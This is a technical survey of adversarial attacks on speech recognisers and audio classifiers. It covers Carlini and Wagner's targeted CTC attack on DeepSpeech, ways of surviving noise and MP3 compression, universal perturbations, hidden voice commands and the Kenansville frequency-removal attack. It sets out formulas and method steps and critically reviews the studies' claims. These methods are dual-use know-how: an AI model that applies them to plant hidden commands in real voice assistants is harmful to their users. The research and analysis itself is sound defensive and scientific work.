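The attacker needs a loss to compute a gradient, and it isn't obvious which loss to use when the target is a phrase. A sound classifier has one score for each class, so the attacker can raise the score of the class they want. DeepSpeech outputs 50 probability distributions per second, each over the letters, the space and a special blank symbol, and a decoder turns them into text. The output doesn't determine which frame should hold which letter of the target phrase.

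DeepSpeech's developers faced the same problem in training, because transcripts don't show when each letter occurs. They used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains in detail. CTC accounts for every possible alignment of the phrase with the audio. An alignment has one symbol per frame and yields the phrase when adjacent repeats are merged and blanks are then deleted. Over six frames, "c c a – t t" and "– c a a – t" both give "cat", with the dash as the blank. A doubled letter needs a blank between its two copies, otherwise "hello" would become "helo".

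The probability of a phrase p is the sum over all its alignments π, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

Pr(p | x) = Σ over π of Πᵢ fᵢ(πᵢ)

CTC(x, p) = −log Pr(p | x)

Here fᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns to symbol πᵢ in frame i. The sum has one term per alignment, and by Hannun's formula, a phrase of 50 characters with no repeats has about 2 × 10⁴⁰ alignments over 100 frames. But partial alignments that have produced the same part of the phrase by the same frame can share the rest of the calculation, so a short recursion computes the exact value. The result is made of sums and products of the network's outputs, so it has a gradient.

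Decoding is harder because finding the most probable phrase can require searching all possible phrases. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame, then merges repeated symbols and deletes blanks. Beam search keeps a list of promising beginnings and adds the probabilities of alignments that produce the same text. Suppose the blank has probability 0.6 and the letter "a" has probability 0.4 in each of two frames. Greedy decoding picks two blanks, with probability 0.36, and outputs nothing. The phrase "a" has three alignments, with probabilities 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, so its total is 0.64 and beam search outputs "a".

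### Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner start from the problem of finding the quietest δ for which the transcript of x + δ is exactly p. Gradient descent can't follow a condition that is simply met or unmet, so they put the CTC loss in its place. Minimising the perturbation's peak also caused trouble. The peak depends on one sample at a time, and once that sample shrinks another becomes the largest, so the search tends to oscillate without settling. They therefore minimise the energy of the perturbation and treat the peak as a limit:

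minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, p), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation quiet and making it succeed. The attack begins with a high limit τ on the perturbation's peak. Whenever it finds a δ that produces the phrase, it lowers τ and continues from there until it finds no further solution. In the code that Carlini released, which differs from the version behind the paper's results, each success multiplies the permitted peak by 0.8, a reduction of 1.9 dB. The Adam optimiser adjusts all the samples of the recording together for up to 5,000 iterations. Earlier work on hidden voice commands, which are noises that a recogniser takes for speech, built its sounds one frame at a time.

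Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings of Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. The attack produced the exact phrase in all 1,000 cases, with a mean perturbation level of −31 dB relative to the speech. The earlier Houdini attack could only steer a recogniser towards phrases that sounded similar to the original. The 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, so the perturbation's peak ranged from about 18% of the speech's to about 0.6%. Each extra character in the target phrase added about 0.1 dB to the perturbation, while a longer original recording made the attack easier. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when ten were generated at once.

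The CTC loss has a drawback for an attacker. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but the loss also falls when the "A" becomes more certain, and the attack spends some of its perturbation on that. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage. It takes the alignment π that the first stage arrived at, keeps it fixed, and applies a separate loss in each frame. Let y(s) be the score of the desired symbol s, and r the highest score of any other symbol. The loss is

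ℓ(y, s) = max(r − y(s), 0)

It is positive while another symbol scores higher than the desired one, and zero otherwise. Carlini and Wagner's preprint and published version both print the difference reversed, as y(s) − r, and also reverse the corresponding loss for silence. The printed formula would be zero when a wrong symbol scores highest and positive when the desired one does, so minimising it would undo the attack. The surrounding text makes clear that Carlini and Wagner meant the version given here.

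Some characters are harder to produce than others, and a single constant c has to be large enough for the hardest. The second stage gives every frame its own constant:

minimise ‖δ‖² + Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓ(yᵢ, πᵢ), subject to dBₓ(δ) < τ

This lowered the mean level from −31 to −38 dB, which cuts the perturbation's peak by more than half. However, the quieter recordings work reliably only against greedy decoding. Under beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original but didn't match the target exactly. The two-frame example above shows how this can happen. If the target is silence, the blank is the most likely token in both frames and the margin loss is already zero, yet beam search outputs "a".

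The next table gives the perturbation level for each goal. The last column converts that level to the perturbation's peak as a share of the recording's peak.

| Goal | Level | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB on average | 2.8% |
| Same, with second stage, greedy decoding only | −38 dB on average | 1.3% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB on average | 12.6% |
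| Classical music to a chosen phrase | −20 dB on average | 10% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

At 50 frames per second, the audio can hold at most 50 characters per second. In one demonstration in Carlini and Wagner's slides, DeepSpeech normally transcribes a recording as "most of them were staring quietly at the big table", but it transcribes the perturbed version as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The attacks on music started from five-second clips and took 20,000 iterations, four times the usual maximum.

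Silence is by far the easiest target, because the attacker only needs either the blank or the space to score highest in each frame. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack than short ones, since in a long one the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the target phrase and keep those that nearly do. In a short recording, the attacker has to add the missing sounds with the perturbation.

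These figures come from one white-box attack on one recogniser in 2018. Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* page lists the project as discontinued, and Mozilla archived the code in June 2025. Newer recognisers, covered in a later section, have different front ends and decoders.

### Why a single step failed

Carlini and Wagner also tried the fast gradient sign method. Its single step could make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a recording but couldn't make it output a chosen phrase. To see why, they measured the CTC loss along two straight lines from the same recording, one in the sign-gradient direction and one towards an adversarial example that the iterative attack had already found. The loss fell faster at first in the sign-gradient direction but then levelled off. Along the other line it kept falling, and the phrase appeared only when the loss was below 10.

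The four-sample frame shows how a gradient can give a wrong prediction when the step is large. For a step of 0.1, the linear prediction was off by less than 1%. A downhill step of 2 turns [1, 0, −1, 0] into [−1, 0, 1, 0]. The predicted power is then 4 − 16 = −12, which is impossible. The actual power is 4 again, because the frame has only changed sign. A search that takes small steps and recomputes the gradient would detect that the power reaches zero halfway.

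Carlini and Wagner blame both the MFCC computation and the many rounds of the recurrent network, and call their result preliminary evidence that the linear explanation of adversarial examples doesn't hold for audio. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, and its result is better evidence about targeted phrases than about audio in general. An untargeted attack succeeds with any error, so a short step may be enough. A targeted attack needs the right symbol in dozens of frames at once, which requires a larger perturbation, and the first gradient is no longer reliable that far from the original.

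### Surviving noise and compression

The attack stops as soon as the transcript is right, so the recording tends to end up barely inside the region where DeepSpeech outputs the target phrase. Even rounding the samples to 16-bit integers can move it back out. According to their slides, Carlini and Wagner had to add random noise during the optimisation so that the phrase survived the rounding.

Stronger noise also destroys the effect. When Carlini and Wagner added random noise to the finished recordings, the target phrase disappeared, even at levels that left DeepSpeech's transcripts of ordinary speech intact. An attacker can prepare for this by minimising the average loss over many random versions of the noise η, which researchers call expectation over transformation:

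minimise the average over η of CTC(x + δ + η, p)

The gradient is then also averaged over the noise, so it points towards changes that work whatever the noise is. Carlini and Wagner used this method to make recordings that withstood noise at −30 dB, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB stronger, or roughly three times the amplitude.

MP3 compression raises a different difficulty. The encoder rounds the strengths of frequency components to a limited set of values, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output as it was, or else makes it jump. The true derivative is zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent has nothing to work with. Carlini and Wagner used the straight-through estimator, which runs the real compression in the forward direction but treats it as the identity function when the gradient comes back:

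∇ₓ J(MP3(x)) ≈ ∇_z J(z), at z = MP3(x)

Hinton proposed this estimator in a 2012 lecture for neurons that output only 0 or 1, according to *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). The estimate is biased. It has the right sign through a single layer of such neurons, but not necessarily through several. It suits MP3 because the decoded file is close to the original, so most small changes to the input reappear in the output, at least on average. Carlini and Wagner expect individual steps to be wrong and rely on the errors averaging out over many iterations. Their recordings survived compression, but the perturbations had to be about 15 dB louder, which is between five and six times the amplitude.

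If the unprotected attack averages −31 dB, these increases would bring it to around −21 dB for noise and −16 dB for MP3. Carlini and Wagner don't give success rates for either test, so their results show that such recordings exist but not how reliably the method finds them. Neither kind of protection carried over to audio played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) notes that the attack failed entirely under those conditions.

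Straight-through gradients work only when a step's output resembles its input. For other steps, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) proposes a generalisation called backward pass differentiable approximation, in which the attacker runs the true step on the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The approximation can be rough, though the attack may then need more iterations. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker or useless, because the attacker was then optimising against the approximation instead of the real system.

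The straight-through gradient failed for two of the several audio transformations that *WaveGuard*'s attacks on a recogniser had to pass through. One converts the sound to a mel spectrogram and back. The other uses linear predictive coding, which describes each frame by a filter and rebuilds the sound from that description. The gradient probably failed because both return a waveform whose samples no longer line up with the original's, even if the two sound alike, so a change to one input sample poorly predicts the change to the same output sample. The researchers had to write differentiable versions of both transformations.

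### The argument for the waveform

When a network takes raw samples as input, ordinary backpropagation reaches the waveform without a differentiable front end. Gong and Poellabauer (2017) published the first attack of this kind on speech, before Carlini and Wagner's, in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*. They attacked classifiers that judge how people speak instead of what they say, and argued that attackers should stop perturbing features.

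Their first objection concerns the rebuilt sound. An attacker who changes features and converts them back adds two things to the recording:

η_overall = η_conversion loss + η_adversarial

MFCCs discard so much of the signal that converting them back to audio can distort a recording more than the adversarial change does. Gong and Poellabauer measured this by reproducing an earlier MFCC attack. The conversion alone distorted the recording as much as their own perturbation would at a step size of ε = 0.101, while a step size of 0.08 was already enough to reduce all their classifiers to chance-level accuracy.

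Ten listeners then judged five recordings of each of three kinds. The adversarial ones used ε = 0.02.

| Recordings | Emotion correct | Gender correct | Sounds natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform attack | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| White noise of equal strength | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rebuilt from MFCCs, no attack | 84% | 58% | 6% |

Listeners could barely tell a speaker's gender from the MFCC versions, which fits the loss of pitch in those coefficients. The panel was small, but the differences are too large for that to matter. However, the comparison depends on how the attacker rebuilds the sound. Kereliuk and colleagues kept the original phases, so an unaltered magnitude spectrogram would reproduce the recording almost exactly. The vocoder of Liao and colleagues rebuilds speech that most listeners can't tell from the original. Gong and Poellabauer's measurement is therefore evidence against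 MFCC inversion as done in 2017, but only weak evidence against perturbing features in general.

Their second objection is that the smallest change to the features may not be a small change to the waveform. That is correct, but it isn't enough to favour perturbing the waveform directly, because the smallest change to the samples may not be the least audible one.

Koerich and colleagues argue for attacking spectrograms instead, because they consider attacks on the waveform much slower given the number of samples in audio. That reason is plausible for their mel spectrograms, but not for their magnitude spectrograms, which have slightly more numbers than the waveform.

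### A gradient that faded before the beginning

Gong and Poellabauer wanted to attack WaveRNN, at the time a leading network for analyzing speech from raw samples. WaveRNN splits the waveform into 40-millisecond frames, runs each through convolutional layers, and feeds the results in order to a recurrent layer, which produces one output at the end. When they computed the gradient for a six-second recording of 96,000 samples, it was close to zero for the first 60,000.

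In a recurrent network, the effect of an early state sᵢ on the last state sₙ is a product with one factor for every step between them:

∂sₙ/∂sᵢ = ∂sₙ/∂sₙ₋₁ · ∂sₙ₋₁/∂sₙ₋₂ · … · ∂sᵢ₊₁/∂sᵢ

If the factors are smaller than one, the product shrinks quickly towards zero. Gong and Poellabauer argue that this must happen because the derivative of tanh, the network's activation function, never exceeds one. But each factor also contains the network's recurrent weights, and large weights can make it greater than one, so the gradient often vanishes but doesn't have to. Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, which also has recurrent layers, without running into this problem. DeepSpeech has an output for every frame, so the CTC loss acts on the early frames directly, and the gradient needn't travel back from the end of the recording.

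As a remedy, Gong and Poellabauer built a second network, WaveCNN, which kept the design of the first layers but replaced the recurrent layer with more convolutional layers. They trained the two networks separately and got similar accuracies. They then computed perturbations on WaveCNN with two sign-gradient steps and tested them on both networks.

The recordings came from IEMOCAP, a collection of 10,039 utterances by ten speakers. The emotion task is to distinguish sad from angry speech, and the speaker task is to identify which of four people is speaking. The table gives error rates before and after the attack.

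| Task | ε | WaveCNN | WaveRNN | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.02 | 12% → 25% | 12% → 31% | 50% |
| Emotion | 0.015 | 15% → 42.5% | 16% → 48% | 50% |
| Speaker | 0.032 | 29% → 44% | 31% → 62% | 75% |

In all three tasks, the perturbations did more damage to WaveRNN than to WaveCNN, the network that supplied the gradients. Gong and Poellabauer attribute the transfer to the networks' similar first layers, which probably learn similar filters. That would explain why the perturbations affected WaveRNN, but not why they affected it more. Part of the damage may be ordinary sensitivity to noise, which can't be ruled out because they played white noise of equal strength to their listeners but report no test of it on the networks. Two sign steps are also a weak attack, so WaveCNN's figures probably understate how vulnerable it was.

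The perturbations weren't especially quiet. Gong and Poellabauer scaled the samples to lie between 0 and 1, so silence sits at 0.5 and the loudest possible sample is 0.5 away from it. A change of 0.02 is 4% of that maximum, or −28 dB, and it is louder relative to a recording that doesn't fill the range. They say the result sounds like normal noise, so listeners who judged the recordings "natural" took them for slightly noisy speech.

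Gender and emotion recognition had nearly the same error rates on clean speech, but under attack, error rates rose much faster for emotion recognition. Gong and Poellabauer conclude that a model's accuracy on clean recordings doesn't indicate how vulnerable it is to attack.

### One perturbation for many sounds

The attacks described so far all compute a new δ for each recording. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) looked for a universal perturbation, a single fixed v that changes a classifier's answer for most of the recordings it is added to. An attacker could prepare v in advance, without knowing the sound it will be added to.

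They compared two methods. The first, a greedy one from work on images, goes through a set of training recordings one after another. If v already fools the classifier on a recording, the method moves on. If not, it finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and clips v to a maximum size. The second, which they call the penalty method, works on batches of recordings and minimises

SPL(v) + c · max(r − f(t), −κ)

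The first term is the level of the perturbation in decibels, computed from its root-mean-square value. In the second, f(t) is the score of the target class and r is the highest score of any other class. This is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, printed with the correct sign and with a lower limit of −κ instead of zero, so the loss keeps falling until the target leads by κ. For an untargeted attack, r replaces f(t), and the score of the true class replaces r. Abdoli and colleagues prove that the penalty method converges to a solution, but they note that the proof is for convex optimisation and neural networks aren't convex.

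The main tests used UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short city sounds in ten classes, such as sirens, drilling and dog barks. The researchers trained five networks that take raw audio samples as input. They computed each perturbation on 1,000 training recordings and tested it on 874 others. The table gives success rates on those 874, with the penalty method's mean SNR in brackets.

| Network | First layer | Greedy, untargeted | Penalty, untargeted | Greedy, targeted | Penalty, targeted |
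|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | learned filters | 41% | 88% (20 dB) | 67% | 85% (23 dB) |
| 1D CNN Gamma | fixed gammatone filters | 74% | 86% (21 dB) | 80% | 89% (23 dB) |
| ENVnet-V2 | learned filters | 67% | 83% (19 dB) | 77% | 88% (22 dB) |
| SincNet | band-pass filters with learned limits | 89% | 92% (30 dB) | 90% | 97% (30 dB) |
| SincNet+VGG19 | band-pass filters with learned limits | 84% | 87% (24 dB) | 87% | 90% (27 dB) |

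The methods differ most on 1D CNN Rand, where the greedy perturbation fooled the network on 91% of the training recordings but only 41% of the test recordings. The penalty method's perturbation fooled it on 90% and 88%. The greedy method ignores a recording once v has moved it just over the boundary, whereas the penalty method uses all the recordings throughout and aims for a margin. But the penalty method's perturbation was also about 5 dB stronger on this network, so the comparison isn't quite even. On SincNet, the penalty method's perturbation was more successful and quieter.

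SincNet was the easiest of the five models to fool, and the attacks on it had the highest SNR. Its first layer consists of band-pass filters and learns only their lower and upper cutoff frequencies. SincNet+VGG19 has a similar first layer but was less vulnerable, so the band-pass filters alone can't be the cause. Fixed gammatone filters did not protect 1D CNN Gamma, since its results under the penalty method were close to those of 1D CNN Rand, a nearly identical network with learned filters.

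The penalty method also worked with a single training recording. It changed 1D CNN Gamma's prediction for 70% of the test recordings, at an SNR of 18.5 dB, and made the network predict a chosen class for 60%, at 19.7 dB. This suggests that the perturbation depends more on the network than on the recordings.

Abdoli and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network that had won a public competition for recognising spoken commands. They used 3,000 training recordings and more than 158,000 test recordings. The penalty method succeeded on 87.5% of them in untargeted attacks and 85% in targeted attacks, at an SNR of about 27 dB. The network's accuracy fell to 19%, which they describe as near random guessing, although guessing among the network's 32 classes would score about 3%.

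Listeners could hear the added noise in these recordings, but still recognised the original sounds. The perturbations also worked poorly when played through the air.

Perturbations computed on one of the five city-sound networks were considerably less effective on the others. Averaged over all 20 pairs, the penalty method's untargeted perturbations succeeded 37% of the time and the greedy method's 27%. Success rates varied widely between pairs. A perturbation computed on 1D CNN Gamma fooled SincNet on 70% of the recordings, but one computed on SincNet fooled 1D CNN Gamma on only 17%. The SincNet perturbation was more than 9 dB weaker relative to the sounds, which may explain much of the difference.

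Targeted perturbations from the penalty method had an average success rate of 13% on other networks. With ten classes, a perturbation with no effect would score about 10%, because that share of the recordings already receives the target label. The greedy method's targeted perturbations reached 27%, although they had been less successful on the networks for which Abdoli and colleagues computed them. All five networks take the same raw samples, so the drop in success comes from differences between the networks rather than from a change of input representation.

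## Sounds that differ to the ear but match in the features

Most of the waveform attacks described so far need the gradient of a particular network. An attacker doesn't need it if they change only what the front end F discards. If two recordings x and x′ produce the same features, F(x) = F(x′), then g(F(x)) = g(F(x′)) for every network g that takes those features as input, whatever its weights, so the attacker only has to know roughly what F discards.

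Take the four-sample frame [1, 2, 3, 4] and its reversal [4, 3, 2, 1]. Without a window, their Fourier transforms are

[1, 2, 3, 4] → 10, −2 + 2j, −2, −2 − 2j

[4, 3, 2, 1] → 10, 2 − 2j, 2, 2 + 2j

The frames [1, 2, 3, 4] and [4, 3, 2, 1] both have the magnitudes 10, 2.83, 2, 2.83 and differ only in phase. At 16,000 samples a second, a frame lasts a quarter of a millisecond, too short for anyone to hear the difference in isolation, but the difference becomes audible over a sequence of frames. If the recording continues with [5, 6, 7, 8], reversing each frame turns a smooth rise from 1 to 8 into 4, 3, 2, 1, 8, 7, 6, 5, with a jump of seven between the two frames. Jumps like this at every join make the sound harsh and noisy.

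Attackers first used this mismatch between hearing and features to try to make commands that a machine recognises but a person hears as noise, which is the opposite of what an ordinary adversarial perturbation aims to do.

### Speech rebuilt from its coefficients

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues) showed that a machine can recognise spoken commands that a person doesn't, and *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) tested the same method more thoroughly. The method computes the MFCCs of a spoken command and rebuilds a sound from them, which adds noise. The new sound keeps what the recogniser uses but loses much of what a listener relies on. Because the attacker doesn't know the recogniser's exact settings, they vary the frame length, the number of coefficients and similar parameters until they find a sound that the machine recognises as the command but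 a person doesn't.

Carlini and colleagues played three commands to an Android phone and an iPhone, both running Google's recogniser, with background noise 15 dB below the commands. They also paid online workers to transcribe the commands and gave them a bonus for each correct answer. Workers could replay a recording, but no worker heard both versions of the same command.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, altered | People, normal | People, altered |
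|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" shows the intended gap between what phones recognize and what people understand. The airplane command became harder for both phones and people, and "call 911" became harder only for phones. Carlini and colleagues had believed their altered "call 911" was unintelligible, but the workers understood it, which they suggest may be because Americans know the phrase so well.

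A second attack used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. The researchers first used gradient descent to find samples with the same coefficients as a normal command, but this hid the speech no better than the first method. They then searched instead for any sound that would lead Sphinx through the right sequence of speech sounds. They also shortened each speech sound to about four frames, from about a dozen in normal speech, which Sphinx can follow but people can't. Only one of 377 human transcriptions had the right meaning, against 74% for normal speech. Sphinx recognised 82 of 100 playings of one command from a loudspeaker half a metre away. In another test, the workers heard an altered phrase between two normal ones, and only 24% tried to transcribe it.

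The information that MFCCs discard explains only part of the effect, because the best-hidden commands also depended on how Sphinx treats duration. One of these commands took 32 hours to compute.

### Four changes that need no model

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, used neither the model nor MFCC inversion. They altered ordinary recordings with four signal operations, alone or in combination:

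1. Reversal within windows plays each short stretch of the recording backwards. It relies on the loss of phase, as in the four-sample example.
2. Random phase replaces each Fourier component a + bj with another that has the same magnitude √(a² + b²). It relies on the same loss.
3. Added high frequencies are loud tones above the range that the system keeps, typically above 8,000 Hz. The system filters them out, but a listener hears them over the speech.
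4. Time compression speeds up the command while preserving its frequencies. Each short frame still has a speech-like spectrum, and recognisers have to tolerate fast talkers.

Unlike the other methods, time compression changes the features, because it leaves fewer frames. It works only if the network can still recognize the faster speech. Random phase worked less often than reversal, which Abdullah and colleagues attribute to not knowing the systems' Fourier settings. Overlap between frames is probably another cause. Magnitudes combined with random phases rarely form a consistent spectrogram, so the magnitudes the system computes from the rebuilt sound differ somewhat from the originals.

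They tested ten systems that transcribe speech and two that recognise speakers. Seven of the twelve were commercial services. For every phrase they tried on every system, they found an altered version that the system still transcribed correctly or attributed to the original speaker. They report this as 100% success, but they could choose among many versions of each phrase, so the figure doesn't measure how often any one version works. They also played some of the most distorted successful versions to seven of the transcription systems through a loudspeaker about 30 cm from the microphone. The systems transcribed 35 of 39 recordings completely. One system failed on all of its recordings at first and succeeded only with less distorted ones.

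Abdullah and colleagues did not run a listening test. They cite hearing research to argue that people hear discontinuous sound as noise, and they consider small listening studies prone to error. On their page of audio samples, they warn that listeners who know the text will understand the commands immediately.

Other work on reversed speech gives some reason for doubt. Gotoh, Tohyama and Houtgast (2017) found in *The effect of permutations of time samples in the speech waveform* that people understand everything when the reversed stretches contain only a few samples. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) report in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* that people also understand speech perfectly when the stretches last 5 to 50 milliseconds. The shortest windows that worked in the loudspeaker tests, between 1 and 3.4 milliseconds, lie between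 these two ranges. Intelligibility may well drop there, but it isn't clear by how much without a listening test on the attack recordings.

Reversing audio in 1-millisecond windows breaks the exact match in the features. Reversal preserves the spectral magnitudes if the reversed stretch coincides with the front end's frame, but a frame of 20 to 25 milliseconds contains many 1-millisecond stretches. For example, a steady 300 Hz tone keeps about half its amplitude at 300 Hz and gains a stronger component at 700 Hz, with about three quarters of the original amplitude. With windows of T seconds, the strongest component of a tone moves by at most 1/(2T) Hz, which is 500 Hz for 1-millisecond windows but only 25 Hz for 20-millisecond windows.

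Experiments with recognisers fit this calculation. Ng and Lee (2021), in *Data Augmentation with Locally-time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained recognisers on the mel filterbank features of normal speech and tested them on speech reversed in windows of 5 to 50 milliseconds. Errors peaked at 5 milliseconds, were comparatively rare between 15 and 30, and rose again towards 50. The windows that caused the fewest errors were about as long as a typical frame. The attack used much shorter windows, which must have changed the features considerably. It succeeded because the systems could still recognise a few short phrases from what remained.

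### Removing the weak parts of speech

The same research group at the University of Florida also tried the reverse, speech that people understand and machines get wrong. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) is named after a recording of "no evil" that a recogniser transcribed as "Kenansville". The attack splits a word or a single speech sound into its frequency components, deletes those weaker than a threshold and rebuilds the sound from the rest. A binary search adjusts the threshold, raising it if the transcript is still correct and lowering it to restore some quality if the transcript is wrong. The search takes at most 15 queries and needs no gradient. A second version uses singular spectrum analysis, which takes its components from patterns in the recording instead of fixed frequencies.

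The researchers attacked single words, single speech sounds and speaker identification across seven systems. They tested the word attack on five recognisers with 1,000 common English words. They took the distortion of the GSM codec, used in 2G phone calls, as the limit of comprehensible speech. Below that limit, all five recognisers eventually got at least 85% of the words wrong. Changing one speech sound, about 31 milliseconds long on average, could spoil the transcription of a sentence. After the researchers removed half the components of one sound, a commercial service transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope". Vowels were the sounds most vulnerable to the Fourier version of the attack.

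Abdullah and colleagues overstated the result of their listening test. Sixty-one people transcribed a one-minute conversation over the phone, with some parts altered. Their mean accuracy was 98% on the unaltered parts and 90% on the altered ones (p = 0.024). The researchers had set their significance threshold at 0.01 and concluded that the attack "create[s] no obstacle for human comprehension". The difference would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05, and missing a strict threshold isn't evidence of no difference. Most listeners still understood the altered speech, so the attack does affect recognisers more than people, though it also makes speech somewhat harder for people to understand.

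In this attack, the sounds are similar but their features differ, probably in part because the logarithm magnifies changes in quiet bands. The attack doesn't rely on the front end discarding audible differences.

The researchers' later results suggest that recognisers fail because the attack leaves empty frequencies, which natural recordings don't contain and training hadn't prepared them for. In 2019, the researchers had thought that recognisers depended on weak components that people ignore. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Attacks as Defenses*, wanted to use the attack to protect audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and tested it against an opponent who adds a little white noise before transcribing. Without the noise, the attack made Google's recogniser fail on more than 90% of the recordings before the distortion passed the GSM limit. With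 the noise, it succeeded on only 50%, so simple noise is a partial defence. Random noise can't restore the deleted speech, but it does fill the empty frequencies, which is probably why it helped the recogniser.

### Transfer to other systems and front ends

In their survey *SoK*, Abdullah and colleagues argue that gradient attacks mostly fail to transfer between speech recognisers, and that attacks on feature extraction depend less on the model. This follows from the equation at the start of the section when the features match exactly. It isn't guaranteed for approximate matches or for the Kenansville attack, which transfer only if different networks react in similar ways.

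The 2019 Kenansville paper gives transfer rates from 3% to 87% between different recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues calculated these rates by counting how many recordings made for one system were at least as distorted as the average successful recording for the other. They didn't play one system's attack recordings to the other. Their method assumes that only the amount of distortion matters, not where it falls.

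In the 2022 study, Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer directly. They used each of three attacks to make 1,000 recordings against DeepSpeech, ran the recordings through three commercial recognisers, and measured the distance in pronunciation between the transcripts and the true text. The distance was between 48 and 50 on all three recognisers for the Kenansville attack, between 2.6 and 24 for Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, and between 14 and 25 for another gradient attack. They didn't match the attacks for distortion, so some of the gap may reflect stronger changes to the sound.

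Attacks that rely on discarded phase should weaken against a raw-waveform model, which receives the phase. The 2019 experiments with the four transformations don't show whether they do. One target was Mozilla's DeepSpeech. The version that Carlini and Wagner attacked computes MFCCs, and the Kenansville paper also describes Mozilla's implementation as using them. Abdullah and colleagues instead list DeepSpeech as an "end-to-end" system without predefined signal processing, and take their success against it as a sign that the attack doesn't need such processing. The front ends of the commercial services are unknown.

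Adolfi and colleagues come closer to a test, although they were comparing machines with human hearing, not building attacks. They gave reversed, shuffled and sped-up speech to several recognisers, including a transformer that takes the waveform directly. All the recognisers responded to the three changes in broadly the same way as one another and as people. The transformer could have used the phase, but it seems to have learned to tolerate much the same changes as the others. A network that receives the phase is therefore not guaranteed to give the same answer to two sounds that differ only in phase, but it may still do so. The similarity to people is also a problem for hidden commands, which need changes that machines tolerate better than people do.

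The Kenansville attack has worked poorly on newer recognisers. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tried it on seven models, three of them versions of the raw-waveform model wav2vec 2.0. At SNRs above 20 dB it didn't significantly raise any model's word error rate, and at lower SNRs people could easily hear the distortion. They note that the original attack used lower-quality recordings than their clean audiobook speech, so it may work best on speech that is already hard to recognise. *DistriBlock* (2023), a study of detecting adversarial audio, tried the attack at three strengths and found that only the strongest, with a nominal SNR of 10 dB, posed a real threat.

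No one appears to have published a test of the four transformations or the Kenansville attack on recognisers released in 2025 or 2026. The short-window attacks of 2019 relied on features that matched only approximately, and newer networks may handle the mismatch differently.

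## Keeping the perturbation inaudible and making it survive a room

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were quiet, but people could still hear them. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues played listeners recordings made with the same method, and 66% reported background noise, compared with 19% for the original recordings.

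### Why a small perturbation can be audible

A maximum norm limits the change to each sample, whatever its frequency and whatever else is sounding at the time. Hearing depends on both. Qin and colleagues use a standard approximation for the quietest audible tone at f hertz, in decibels of sound pressure:

ATH(f) = 3.64 · (f/1000)^(−0.8) − 6.5 · e^(−0.6 · (f/1000 − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · (f/1000)⁴

The formula gives a hearing threshold of 23 dB at 100 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, so a 100 Hz tone needs about 25 times the amplitude of a 3,300 Hz tone to be audible. Two perturbations can therefore have the same maximum norm even though only one of them is audible.

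A loud sound also hides weaker sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called frequency masking. Models of it use the Bark scale, which divides the range of hearing into 24 bands that match the ear's own resolution. In the model that Qin and colleagues use, a masker with level P at position b on this scale hides anything at its own frequency that is weaker than

P − 6.025 − 0.275 · b

This limit falls by 27 dB per Bark below the masker's frequency. Above that frequency, it falls at the same rate if the masker's level P is 40 dB or less, and by only 27 − 0.37 · (P − 40) dB per Bark if the masker is louder. For example, a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz hides other sounds at that frequency up to about 52 dB. It also hides sounds up to 32 dB at 1,165 Hz and up to 25 dB at 850 Hz, although sounds of 3 or 4 dB would be audible at both frequencies in silence. The tone doesn't hide any sounds at 3,300 Hz.

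Masking also extends over time. After a loud sound, the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover, and until then it may miss a weaker sound at the same frequency (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021, *Dompteur*). Qin and colleagues use only frequency masking.

### A limit in the spectrum, a search in the waveform

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a recogniser that takes filterbank energies and writes out its transcript piece by piece. They had white-box access. Their method starts by computing a masking threshold for every frame of the original recording:

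1. It cuts the recording into frames of 2,048 samples, with a new frame every 512, and computes the level of each frequency. It then shifts the scale so that the loudest component stands at 96 dB. This is a convention, since the attacker doesn't know how loudly anyone will play the recording.
2. It picks out the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that are audible in silence and are the strongest component within half a Bark.
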